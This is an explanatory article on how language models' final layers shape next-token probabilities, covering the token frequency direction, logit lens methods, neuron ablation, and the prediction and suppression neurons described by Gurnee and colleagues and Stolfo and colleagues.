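# Token frequency neurons and prediction and suppression neurons in the final layers of language models

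## How the last layers turn a hidden state into next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next in a text. Most of the network's computation is used to work out which tokens fit the context. A smaller part, concentrated in the last layers, adjusts the prediction itself, and some of that adjustment comes from individual neurons whose function can be described. Prediction and suppression neurons raise or lower the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years or opening parentheses. Token frequency neurons shift the whole prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency.

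*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, January 2024) described prediction and suppression neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, June 2024) added token frequency neurons. Both groups suspected that these neurons help keep a model's confidence in line with its accuracy. To judge whether they are right, readers need to know how a model turns its last hidden state into probabilities and how researchers measure one neuron's contribution to that process.

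### One token position, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. The usual description of it comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Each layer makes two additions. An attention module brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After L layers the vector is a plain sum:

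h_L = h_0 + Σ_k (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to L

Here h_0 is the vector that the model looks up for the input token. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers, and its vector has 768 entries.

The MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The input x is the residual stream after normalisation, and the b terms are learned constants. In GPT-2 Small, W_in turns 768 numbers into 3,072. The function σ, usually one called GELU, then acts on each of the 3,072 separately: it leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squashes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. Each of these 3,072 entries is a neuron. Neuron i has an activation and a contribution to the residual stream:

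n_i = σ(w_in,i · x + b_i), contribution = n_i w_out,i

Each neuron contributes a number, which depends on the context, times a vector of output weights, which is the same in every context. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about a last-layer neuron from its output weights alone. They label neurons by layer and index, counting from zero, so "23.417" is neuron 417 of layer 23.

Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated MLP (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A neuron's activation in a gated MLP is the product of two values computed from x, and it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The output works the same way as in an ungated MLP, except that one neuron can now have a large effect in either direction along its output weight vector.

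After the last layer comes a final normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain γ and bias β to each entry:

LN(x) = γ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both versions divide the whole vector by a single number. If one neuron makes the vector longer, that number grows, and every other component's contribution shrinks.

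The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so W_U has 50,257 rows, and the logit of token v is the dot product of row u_v with the normalised vector. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

z = W_U LN(h_L), P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities, so raising one token's logit by 2.3 multiplies its odds against every other token by about ten. Dividing all the logits by the same number greater than one flattens the distribution but keeps the ranking. For example, three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving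 the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Describing a prediction with a few numbers

The simplest prediction ignores context altogether. The unigram distribution, or token frequency distribution, gives each token its share of a corpus:

P_freq(v) = (occurrences of v) / (all tokens in the corpus)

A predictor that cannot see the preceding text can do no better than this.

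Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 nats when all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens are equally likely. In the three-token example above, halving the logits raises entropy from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. Papers on these neurons treat higher entropy as lower confidence, but this is only a convenient proxy, because a model can also spread its probability when the text really could continue in many ways.

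The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it isn't symmetric, so the order matters. Stolfo and colleagues put the token frequency distribution first and the model's output distribution second.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is −log P_model(true token). The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gives the true token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if the probability is 0.01. If the next token in some context follows a distribution P and the model outputs Q, the expected loss is H(P) + D_KL(P‖Q). No model can reduce the entropy term H(P), so training can lower the expected loss only by bringing Q closer to P.

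This is also why one would expect a model to be somewhat calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the tokens that a calibrated model predicts with probability 0.9, about nine in ten are correct. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy, since a model that output the unigram distribution everywhere would be perfectly calibrated on its corpus but almost useless for predicting the next token.

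### Why hedging lowers the loss

Hedging here means lowering the probability of the favoured token to avoid a large loss when that token is wrong. The term does not refer to words like "perhaps" in the model's text.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its top token and 0.001 to the token that is correct whenever the top token is wrong. If the model lowers the top token's probability to 0.90, the total probability of all other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.10. If their probabilities all grow by the same factor, the 0.001 rises to 0.01.

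- When the favourite is right, the loss goes up by log(0.99 / 0.90), about 0.095 nats.
- When the favourite is wrong, the loss goes down by log(0.01 / 0.001), about 2.3 nats.

If the model's favourite token is wrong with probability q, hedging breaks even when 2.3 q = 0.095 (1 − q), or at q of about 4%. Hedging lowers the average loss by 0.14 nats per token if the favourite is wrong 10% of the time, but raises it by 0.07 if the favourite is wrong only 1% of the time. Cross-entropy therefore favours a mechanism that lowers confidence only in contexts where the model tends to be overconfident.

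The effect on loss also depends on which tokens receive the freed probability. If the true token's probability only doubles, from 0.001 to 0.002, the reduction in loss when the favourite is wrong drops to 0.69 nats and the break-even point rises to about 12%. Two neurons that lower the favourite's probability by the same amount can therefore reduce loss by quite different amounts.

### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

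Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, researchers can ask what a single neuron adds to each logit. They multiply its output weights by the unembedding matrix, W_U w_out,i, which yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. With s for the denominator of the final normalisation, and the learned gain already folded into W_U, neuron i contributes this much to the logit of token v:

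n_i (u_v · w_out,i) / s

Direct logit attribution multiplies a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix. This doesn't require running the model on any text, and sorting the resulting values shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. Gurnee and colleagues first centre the weight matrices, which removes shifts that LayerNorm or softmax would cancel anyway.

Direct logit attribution has two weaknesses. First, later layers may erase what an earlier component wrote, so the method credits that component with an effect that never reaches the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this in a four-layer model. Neurons in the final layer avoid this problem because no layer comes after them. Second, and this applies to final-layer neurons too, the formula treats s as fixed, although the neuron's own output helps determine it. As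 a result, a neuron that works mainly by changing the denominator appears to have almost no effect.

The logit lens applies the same idea to the whole residual stream. It gets a provisional prediction from an intermediate layer k by applying the final normalisation and unembedding to that layer's output, W_U LN(h_k), as if the remaining layers did nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, because intermediate layers may represent the same information differently. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect on later outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses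 it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finds that readouts from the middle layers often name concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, while readouts from the last few layers give the predicted next token. This gives some reason to look for output-adjusting neurons near the end of the network.

A lens shows what can be read from a vector, which may differ from what the model uses. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows this difference in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the state can be read with the lens both at the city's token and at the position where the answer will appear. Swapping the state for another at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92 to 98% of cases, but the model did not use the state information at the answer position.

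### Testing a neuron by changing it

For neurons the standard intervention is mean ablation. The researcher records the neuron's average activation over a sample of text and substitutes that average for the actual value. For a final-layer neuron this changes the last hidden state x to

x′ = x + (mean(n_i) − n_i) w_out,i

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average instead of zero keeps the neuron's constant contribution and removes only what varies with the context. The result is unusually easy to interpret for a neuron in the final MLP, because only the normalisation after it can change in response. Ablating a neuron in the middle of a network also changes the output of later layers, which may partly compensate for the ablation.

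Stolfo and colleagues define the total effect of a neuron as the average absolute change in loss after mean ablation:

TE(i) = average of |loss(x) − loss(x′)|

To measure how much of a neuron's effect depends on a particular path, researchers repeat the ablation while holding that path fixed. For the path through the LayerNorm scale, they normalise x′ with the denominator computed from x. This gives the direct effect, DE, and 1 − DE/TE is the share of the total effect, TE, that depended on the fixed path. The same method works for any path that an experimenter can hold fixed, including a single direction among the logits. A direct effect is therefore defined relative to the path held fixed, so direct effects from different experiments aren't comparable.

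Because the formula takes an absolute value, a large total effect shows that the neuron affects the loss but not whether it helps or hurts. To determine that, one needs the signed change, preferably computed separately for positions where the model was right and where it was wrong.

### Neurons that detect and neurons that act

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in GPT-2 models that each respond to one particular word, mostly in the first two layers, and others that respond to a comma in the previous token, to plurals or to medical text. Such descriptions often fail because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts. This has led much of the field to study other units instead.

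Every neuron has both input and output weights, but neurons in the final layers are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to motor neurons in an animal, which drive muscles and don't represent anything in particular about the scene. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of all year tokens has a clear effect even if it activates in a wide mix of contexts. Describing that effect doesn't explain why training produced it, and the proposed explanations, hedging and calibration, also need evidence from the activations.

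Four types of output-side neuron recur in this research. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged, while a suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. A token frequency neuron shifts logits across the vocabulary according to how common each token is, which moves the output towards or away from the unigram distribution. An entropy neuron has little direct effect on any logit and changes the spread of the distribution through the denominator of the final normalisation.

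## 2023: word frequency found as a direction in the output space

The ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia account for about a quarter of its text, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026). A language model's predictions have to reflect this imbalance, and in 2023 researchers traced part of how they do so to one learned vector in the last step of GPT-2 and BERT. The vector shifts each token's logit by an amount that depends on the token's frequency and is the same in every context.

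### The best prediction without context

A predictor without access to the preceding text has to output the same distribution Q at every position. Its average loss is H(P_freq) + D_KL(P_freq‖Q), which is lowest when Q equals the unigram distribution P_freq. Putting all the probability on the most frequent token would maximize accuracy, but the loss would be infinite whenever another token came next.

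Frequency still matters once the context is known. By Bayes' rule,

log P(v | context) = log P(context | v) + log P_freq(v) + constant

where the constant is the same for every token. The first term measures how well the context fits the token, and the second how common the token is. A network could in principle compute the two terms in different places.

### Adding log frequency to the logits

Take a model's logits z and add a multiple a of each token's log frequency:

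z′_v = z_v + a log P_freq(v)

Since exp(a log P_freq(v)) = P_freq(v)^a, softmax turns this into

P′(v) = P_model(v) P_freq(v)^a / Σ_w P_model(w) P_freq(w)^a

The new probability is proportional to the old one times the token's frequency to the power a. This favours common tokens when a is positive and rare ones when it is negative. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so one can subtract the mean log frequency from each token's log frequency. The resulting vector, with one entry per vocabulary token, is the frequency direction.

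Suppose "the", "city" and "Zagreb" make up 5%, 0.05% and 0.0005% of a corpus, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in some context. With a = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so "the" becomes the most likely word. With a = −0.2, they become about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77.

If all the logits are equal, a = 1 produces exactly the unigram distribution. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, a = −1 cancels the frequency term in Bayes' rule and leaves only the fit between token and context. Machine-learning researchers call this second case logit adjustment and use it when some classes are much rarer than others but matter just as much. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes subtracting log class frequency after training. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) also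 describes adding a multiple of it during training, so that the network has to learn only what class frequency doesn't account for.

### Frequency comes first in training

Language models learn token frequencies before almost anything else. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained versions of GPT-2 and BERT and two recurrent networks. At about 200 points in training, they measured the average KL divergence between the unigram distribution and each model's predictions. All four models' predictions first moved towards the unigram distribution, then away from it and towards predictions based only on neighbouring tokens. The early shift happened even when it made predictions worse. For the rare word "lollipop", the learning curve moved towards the frequency-based prediction even though that prediction was worse than random chance.

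*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same order in over 1,400 checkpoints. These included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The larger models later moved further from the unigram distribution than the smaller ones.

The gradient of the loss suggests why frequency comes first. At one position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token v is P_model(v), minus one if v is the true token. Averaged over a corpus, this is

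(average of P_model(v)) − P_freq(v)

A model can remove this difference with a shift that is the same everywhere, before it has learned anything about context.

If models always learn this, developers could supply it from the start. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, tried this with translation models whose final layer has a bias, a learned constant for each token. They set the bias to the log unigram distribution before training. The output is then proportional to a contextual distribution times the unigram distribution, which is the formula above with a = 1. On five of six datasets, these models scored at least as well as models with a zero bias or no bias. They also reached good scores earlier on five of six.

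When Meister and colleagues removed the frequency bias from a trained model, its usual tendency to give common words higher probability appeared to reverse, which suggests the rest of the network had specialised in other things. In models whose bias started at zero, the bias hardly changed during training, even though it was the obvious place to store word frequencies, so those models must have stored them elsewhere. GPT-2 must also store them elsewhere, because it has no such per-token bias.

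### One bias vector in GPT-2 and BERT

GPT-2 has a bias just before the unembedding matrix, the vector β in its final LayerNorm. Multiplying β by the unembedding matrix gives W_U β, a fixed list of 50,257 numbers that is added to the logits. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues studied the effect of adding these numbers.

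They ran 5,000 text sequences through four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, a model that fills in masked words. For each model they averaged the predicted distributions over all positions, with and without β, and measured the KL divergence between the average and the token frequencies of the training corpus. They ranked the vocabulary by W_U β and by corpus frequency and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. For GPT-2 they also reported perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

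| Model | KL from corpus frequency, with → without bias | Spearman correlation | Perplexity, with → without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 → 0.83 | 0.78 | 19.4 → 65.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 → 0.34 | 0.43 | 14.6 → 21.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.61 | 12.7 → 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.70 | 11.4 → 12.1 |
| BERT base | 0.20 → 0.39 | 0.84 | not reported |
| BERT large | 0.21 → 0.39 | 0.74 | not reported |

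Without the bias, every model gives too much probability to rare words and too little to common ones. The increase in perplexity corresponds to 1.2 nats of extra loss per token in GPT-2 Small, but only 0.06 nats in GPT-2 XL. The correlation in XL is still 0.70, so the bias there points roughly along the frequency direction but doesn't move the output very far. BERT's prediction head has two other biases, one of them a per-token bias like the one Meister and colleagues studied. Removing either raises the divergence by only 0.02 or 0.03.

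The 0.14 for the intact models is the divergence between their predictions, averaged over many contexts, and the corpus word frequencies. A perfect model would score zero, because its predictions would average out to those frequencies. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the model shifts its predictions towards common words in any particular context. Chang and Bergen instead measured the divergence at each position and then averaged, which is why their trained models end up far from the unigram distribution.

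Two further tests support the frequency interpretation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, whose vocabulary is quite different from that of the original corpus. The correlation of W_U β with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with frequency in the original corpus fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73. They also found that hidden states in BERT base are nearly perpendicular to the bias before it is added, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, and concluded that the frequency information enters only in the prediction head. This conclusion is a bit strong, since random vectors of the same dimension would average about 0.03, and they report the figure only for BERT base.

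### Turning the bias down

If β mostly encodes frequency, scaling it down should make generated text more varied. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied β by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and let GPT-2 continue 10-word prompts. They measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences. They measured quality with perplexity and MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing.

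In GPT-2 Small, λ = 0.6 raised diversity from 0.49 to 0.59 but cut MAUVE from 0.85 to 0.18. The samples contained more proper names, more repetition and more broken grammar. The two largest models did better. In GPT-2 Large, with λ = 0.5, diversity rose from 0.47 to 0.50 and MAUVE from 0.90 to 0.91, while perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 12.9. GPT-2 XL gave similar results at λ = 0.7.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that larger models predict rare words accurately enough to tolerate the change. A simpler possibility is that the same λ removes much less in a large model. Deleting the bias entirely raises perplexity by 6% in GPT-2 XL, whereas λ = 0.6 already raises it by 24% in GPT-2 Small. The gains appeared only with sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens at each step. With plain sampling from the full distribution, λ = 0.5 cut MAUVE in GPT-2 Large from 0.77 to 0.53, presumably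 because many of the rare words that gained probability were bad continuations.

They also compare the bias to logit adjustment, suggesting that language models learn the technique without being designed to use it. The analogy is loose, because logit adjustment adds the frequency term in training and leaves it out at test time to treat all classes equally, while a language model keeps its bias at test time and still favours common words.

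### Where larger models keep frequency

The average predictions of GPT-2 Large and XL match the corpus frequencies as well as GPT-2 Small's do, with almost no contribution from the bias in their final normalisation. Many newer models, including Llama 3, have no such bias.

Part of the answer lies in the unembedding matrix. A vector in the hidden state can shift 50,257 logits by frequency only if the rows of that matrix encode frequency along a common direction. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derived why they should. The log probability of token v is its row u_v times the normalised hidden state h, minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Averaging over contexts gives approximately

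log(average P_model(v)) ≈ u_v · (average h) − constant

The average hidden state therefore points along the frequency direction if average predictions follow corpus frequencies and the approximation is good. The approximation seems good enough, because a linear regression on the rows explained 86 to 89% of the variance in log average probability for Pythia 2.8B, GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2, but almost none for random targets.

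Cho and colleagues then edited single rows along this direction to raise or lower a token's average probability by a chosen factor of up to 20. The result was off by about 20% on average in the smallest GPT-2 and by nearly a factor of two in GPT-2 XL.

In 2024, linear regression on the embeddings of 18 popular open models found a token frequency direction in base, instruction-tuned and code models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its correlation with log token frequency was typically about 0.9. How much the models rely on this direction is less clear. In GPT-2 Small, pushing the final hidden state along it replaced the predicted " Paris" with more common or rarer city names, but strong effects required a push about ten times larger than for other features. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) inverts the unembedding matrix to find the hidden state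 that would output the corpus frequencies, and uses the result to filter frequency effects out of text embeddings.

The formula from Cho and colleagues also helps explain what changes with model size, because the average hidden state includes β. Where β contributes little, the layers themselves must add a vector with a constant frequency component. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found something like this in five of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of which have no final bias. In these models, a few entries of the last hidden state are extreme for most inputs, and together they promote common tokens.

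In Pythia-12B there are 36 such entries out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from about 7,500 to 11,100. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those 36 entries, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 contexts. The entries' effect hardly depends on context. Even where Pythia-12B correctly predicts " States", they add about 5 to the logit of " the", and the other entries must outweigh this. Many of the 36 entries coincide with large values in the last MLP's output weights, which suggests that final-layer neurons produce part of this constant effect.

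### Frequent tokens in early layers

Frequency information could also enter the residual stream much earlier and remain there. Gupta and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the tuned lens to read a provisional prediction from every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about 33% at the output. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early candidates. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining, with the model relying on frequency until it has gathered enough context.

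The plain logit lens gives the opposite result, with most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers coming from outside the thousand most frequent. A nearly random readout would usually do the same, because tens of thousands of tokens fall into this group, so the result doesn't show that early layers favour rare words. Logit-lens readouts can also be skewed well beyond the first layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B their average differs from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that after the first layer of a 12-layer model, the logit lens predicts the right token 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. The gap closes only at the last layer.

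A frequent token in a logit-lens readout would be weak evidence too. The lens includes the final bias β, so in GPT-2 Small it adds the frequency shift found by Kobayashi and colleagues to every layer's readout, whether or not that layer contributed to the shift. The lens can also favor particular words in other settings. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applies it to a language model that receives images, and up to about layer 45 the lens ranks "dog" above "cat" even on image patches that show a cat. The Jacobian lens distinguishes the two animals from the first layer, though not in the smaller models that the paper tests.

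The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers, but it could show frequent tokens even if a layer had done nothing to promote them. It is trained to reproduce the final prediction as closely as possible from an intermediate vector. If that vector held no useful information, the best fit would be the average final prediction, which is close to the unigram distribution.

Gupta and colleagues checked for probe bias in two ways. First, they found that the tuned lens's average probabilities matched those of the final layer, but a lens fitted to an uninformative vector would also pass this test. Second, they retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is better evidence, although "the" shares the frequency direction with other common tokens, which kept their full weight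 and could have raised its ranking. The safest interpretation is that early layers don't yet hold enough information to improve on predictions based on token frequency. It is not yet known whether they actively write a frequency-based guess.

### Why the shift should depend on context

The final bias and the outlier entries both act as nearly constant shifts, and a constant shift can be right only on average. Suppose that in some context the next token really follows a distribution T while the model outputs P. Adding a small multiple a of log frequency changes the expected loss at the rate

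Σ_v (P(v) − T(v)) log P_freq(v)

This is the average log frequency of the tokens that the model predicts, minus that of the tokens that actually follow. If it is negative, the model gives too much probability to rare tokens and a positive *a* lowers the loss; if it is positive, a negative *a* lowers the loss. Training can tune a fixed bias until this quantity averages zero over the corpus, but the errors in individual contexts remain. For instance, a model might give too much probability to rare names in encyclopedia articles and to common words in program code.

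To correct both errors, a model needs a component that supplies a different value of *a* in each context. The token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described in June 2024 can do this because their activations vary with the context. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) traces how a related specialisation for rare tokens develops in training.

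## January 2024: neurons that raise or lower a set of related tokens

A shift along the frequency direction affects every token in the vocabulary, but most of the output-side neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described in January 2024 affect one set of related tokens. The method for finding these neurons builds on two earlier papers about what MLPs (feed-forward layers) add to a prediction.

### Earlier evidence that MLPs promote tokens

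Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared each neuron to an entry in a lookup table. The input weights are the key, which matches certain patterns in the preceding text. The output weights are the value, and multiplying them by the unembedding matrix gives a ranking of the vocabulary. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, they took the passage that activated each neuron most and checked whether the word that followed it was at the top of the neuron's ranking. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

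Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, then asked whether MLPs mainly raise the right tokens or lower the wrong ones. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the neuron that raised its score most added 8.5 on average, and the one that lowered it most subtracted 4.9. When a token lost first place, the first neuron added 4.0 and the second subtracted 3.6, and the average effect of the ten neurons was close to zero. They concluded that tokens usually lose first place because others overtake them, and that MLPs work by promoting tokens.

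The last two layers didn't fit this account, because some of the dominant neurons there strongly pushed down the leading token. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme values to small groups of neurons, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2. Some were in the upper layers and promoted generally unlikely tokens, such as rare words. Others appeared at all depths and promoted common words. Both groups seem more like frequency shifts than concepts, although the paper didn't compare them with token frequencies. The 2020 paper had also suggested that a layer might "veto" the leading candidate. When an MLP changed the top prediction, the new top token was rarely the MLP's own top-ranked token.

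### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues started from a different question, whether training the same kind of model several times produces the same neurons each time. They expected neurons that recur to be easier to interpret. They compared five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. Each model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 neurons in total.

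They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. For each neuron in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With so many candidates, the best match can look good by chance. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

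excess correlation of neuron i = average over the four models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal, though they acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually had one in all four. Among universal neurons, the correlations for the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average.

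Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each respond to one specific feature. In the later layers, almost all of them also affect the logits in a clear pattern. This pattern depends only on the output weights, so Gurnee and colleagues could look for it in every neuron, universal or not.

### Classifying a neuron by the shape of its effects

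Direct logit attribution yields 50,257 numbers for each GPT-2 neuron, and nobody can read such lists for 98,304 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues instead classified neurons by how the numbers are distributed:

1. Compare the neuron's output weights with each token's row in the unembedding matrix, using cosine similarity: c_v = (u_v · w_out) / (‖u_v‖ ‖w_out‖).
2. Calculate the mean μ and the variance σ² of these values over all V tokens. The variance is large if the neuron affects many tokens considerably.
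3. Calculate the skew, (1/V) Σ_v ((c_v − μ)/σ)³. It is positive if the extreme values are mostly above the mean and negative if they are mostly below it.
4. Calculate the kurtosis, (1/V) Σ_v ((c_v − μ)/σ)⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher if a few tokens have extreme values.

High kurtosis indicates a prediction neuron when the skew is positive and a suppression neuron when the skew is negative. High variance indicates a third type, the partition neuron, which raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the rest.

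Consider a made-up vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, ten of which are years. Four neurons might have these values:

| Neuron | Cosine similarities | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.3 for years; 0.02 for half the rest, −0.02 for the other half | 0.0013 | 5.6 | 47 |
| Suppression | the same with all signs reversed | 0.0013 | −5.6 | 47 |
| Partition | 0.1 for half of all tokens, −0.1 for the other half | 0.0100 | 0 | 1 |
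| Ordinary | bell curve with standard deviation 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0 | 3 |

The years are 1% of the vocabulary but account for nearly all of the first neuron's kurtosis. Each lies 8.3 standard deviations above the mean, and 8.3 to the fourth power is about 4,700, so together they contribute 1% of that, or about 47, to the kurtosis.

The skew matters because softmax depends only on differences between logits. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, lowering ten logits by one has the same effect as raising the other 990 by one. Suppression therefore differs from prediction in whether the small group of logits falls or rises relative to the rest.

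The test uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the output weights, so a neuron can pass with almost no influence on the prediction. A neuron that moved each logit in proportion to its token's log frequency would probably have high variance, and variance alone wouldn't distinguish it from a partition neuron. The test can also miss neurons that act on several sets at once. If a neuron in the example raised five sets of ten tokens by 0.3 and lowered five other sets by the same amount, its skew would be zero and its kurtosis only about 9.

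Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate such mixtures. Their method rotates a neuron's weight vector towards directions with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. To test the directions they found in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, they fed output weight vectors into the model and had it generate tokens from them. Removing one direction made that direction's tokens 87 to 90% rarer in the generated text, while removing a different one made them slightly more common. One neuron's weights can therefore hold several separable sets of tokens, though the test doesn't measure how much each set matters when the neuron acts on a real prediction.

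### Years, parentheses and leading spaces

High kurtosis means that a few tokens stand out, but those tokens may be unrelated. To test whether they are related, Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automatic labels, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all in capitals. For each label, they calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's logit effects is removed by splitting the tokens by that label. In the example above, the label "is a year" accounts for 69% of the prediction neuron's variance.

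In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years, and other neurons lower them. Another suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single digits. Several neurons often act on the same set of tokens.

The clearest partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. In GPT-2's vocabulary a leading space usually marks the start of a word, so this neuron shifts probability between starting a new word and continuing the current one. This distinction is much broader than whether the next token is a year, but the neuron still favors one kind of token over another rather than changing the model's overall confidence, an effect Gurnee and colleagues attribute to entropy neurons.

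### Prediction neurons first, suppression neurons last

Gurnee and colleagues calculated skew and kurtosis for all neurons in the five GPT-2 Medium models and compared the layers. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but near the very end, suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them. The pattern is nearly identical across the five seeds.

Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern as GPT-2, even though they use separate matrices to look up input tokens and to produce output logits. GPT-2 could have been a special case because it uses one matrix for both, and a neuron whose output weights resemble a token's row might then be doing something with the input token.

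Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models by adding Microsoft's Phi family. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were most common in the final ones. Their shares varied a lot between model families. In Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, five to eight times their density in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues interpret this sequence as two late stages of inference, in which a model first assembles candidates and then sharpens the result.

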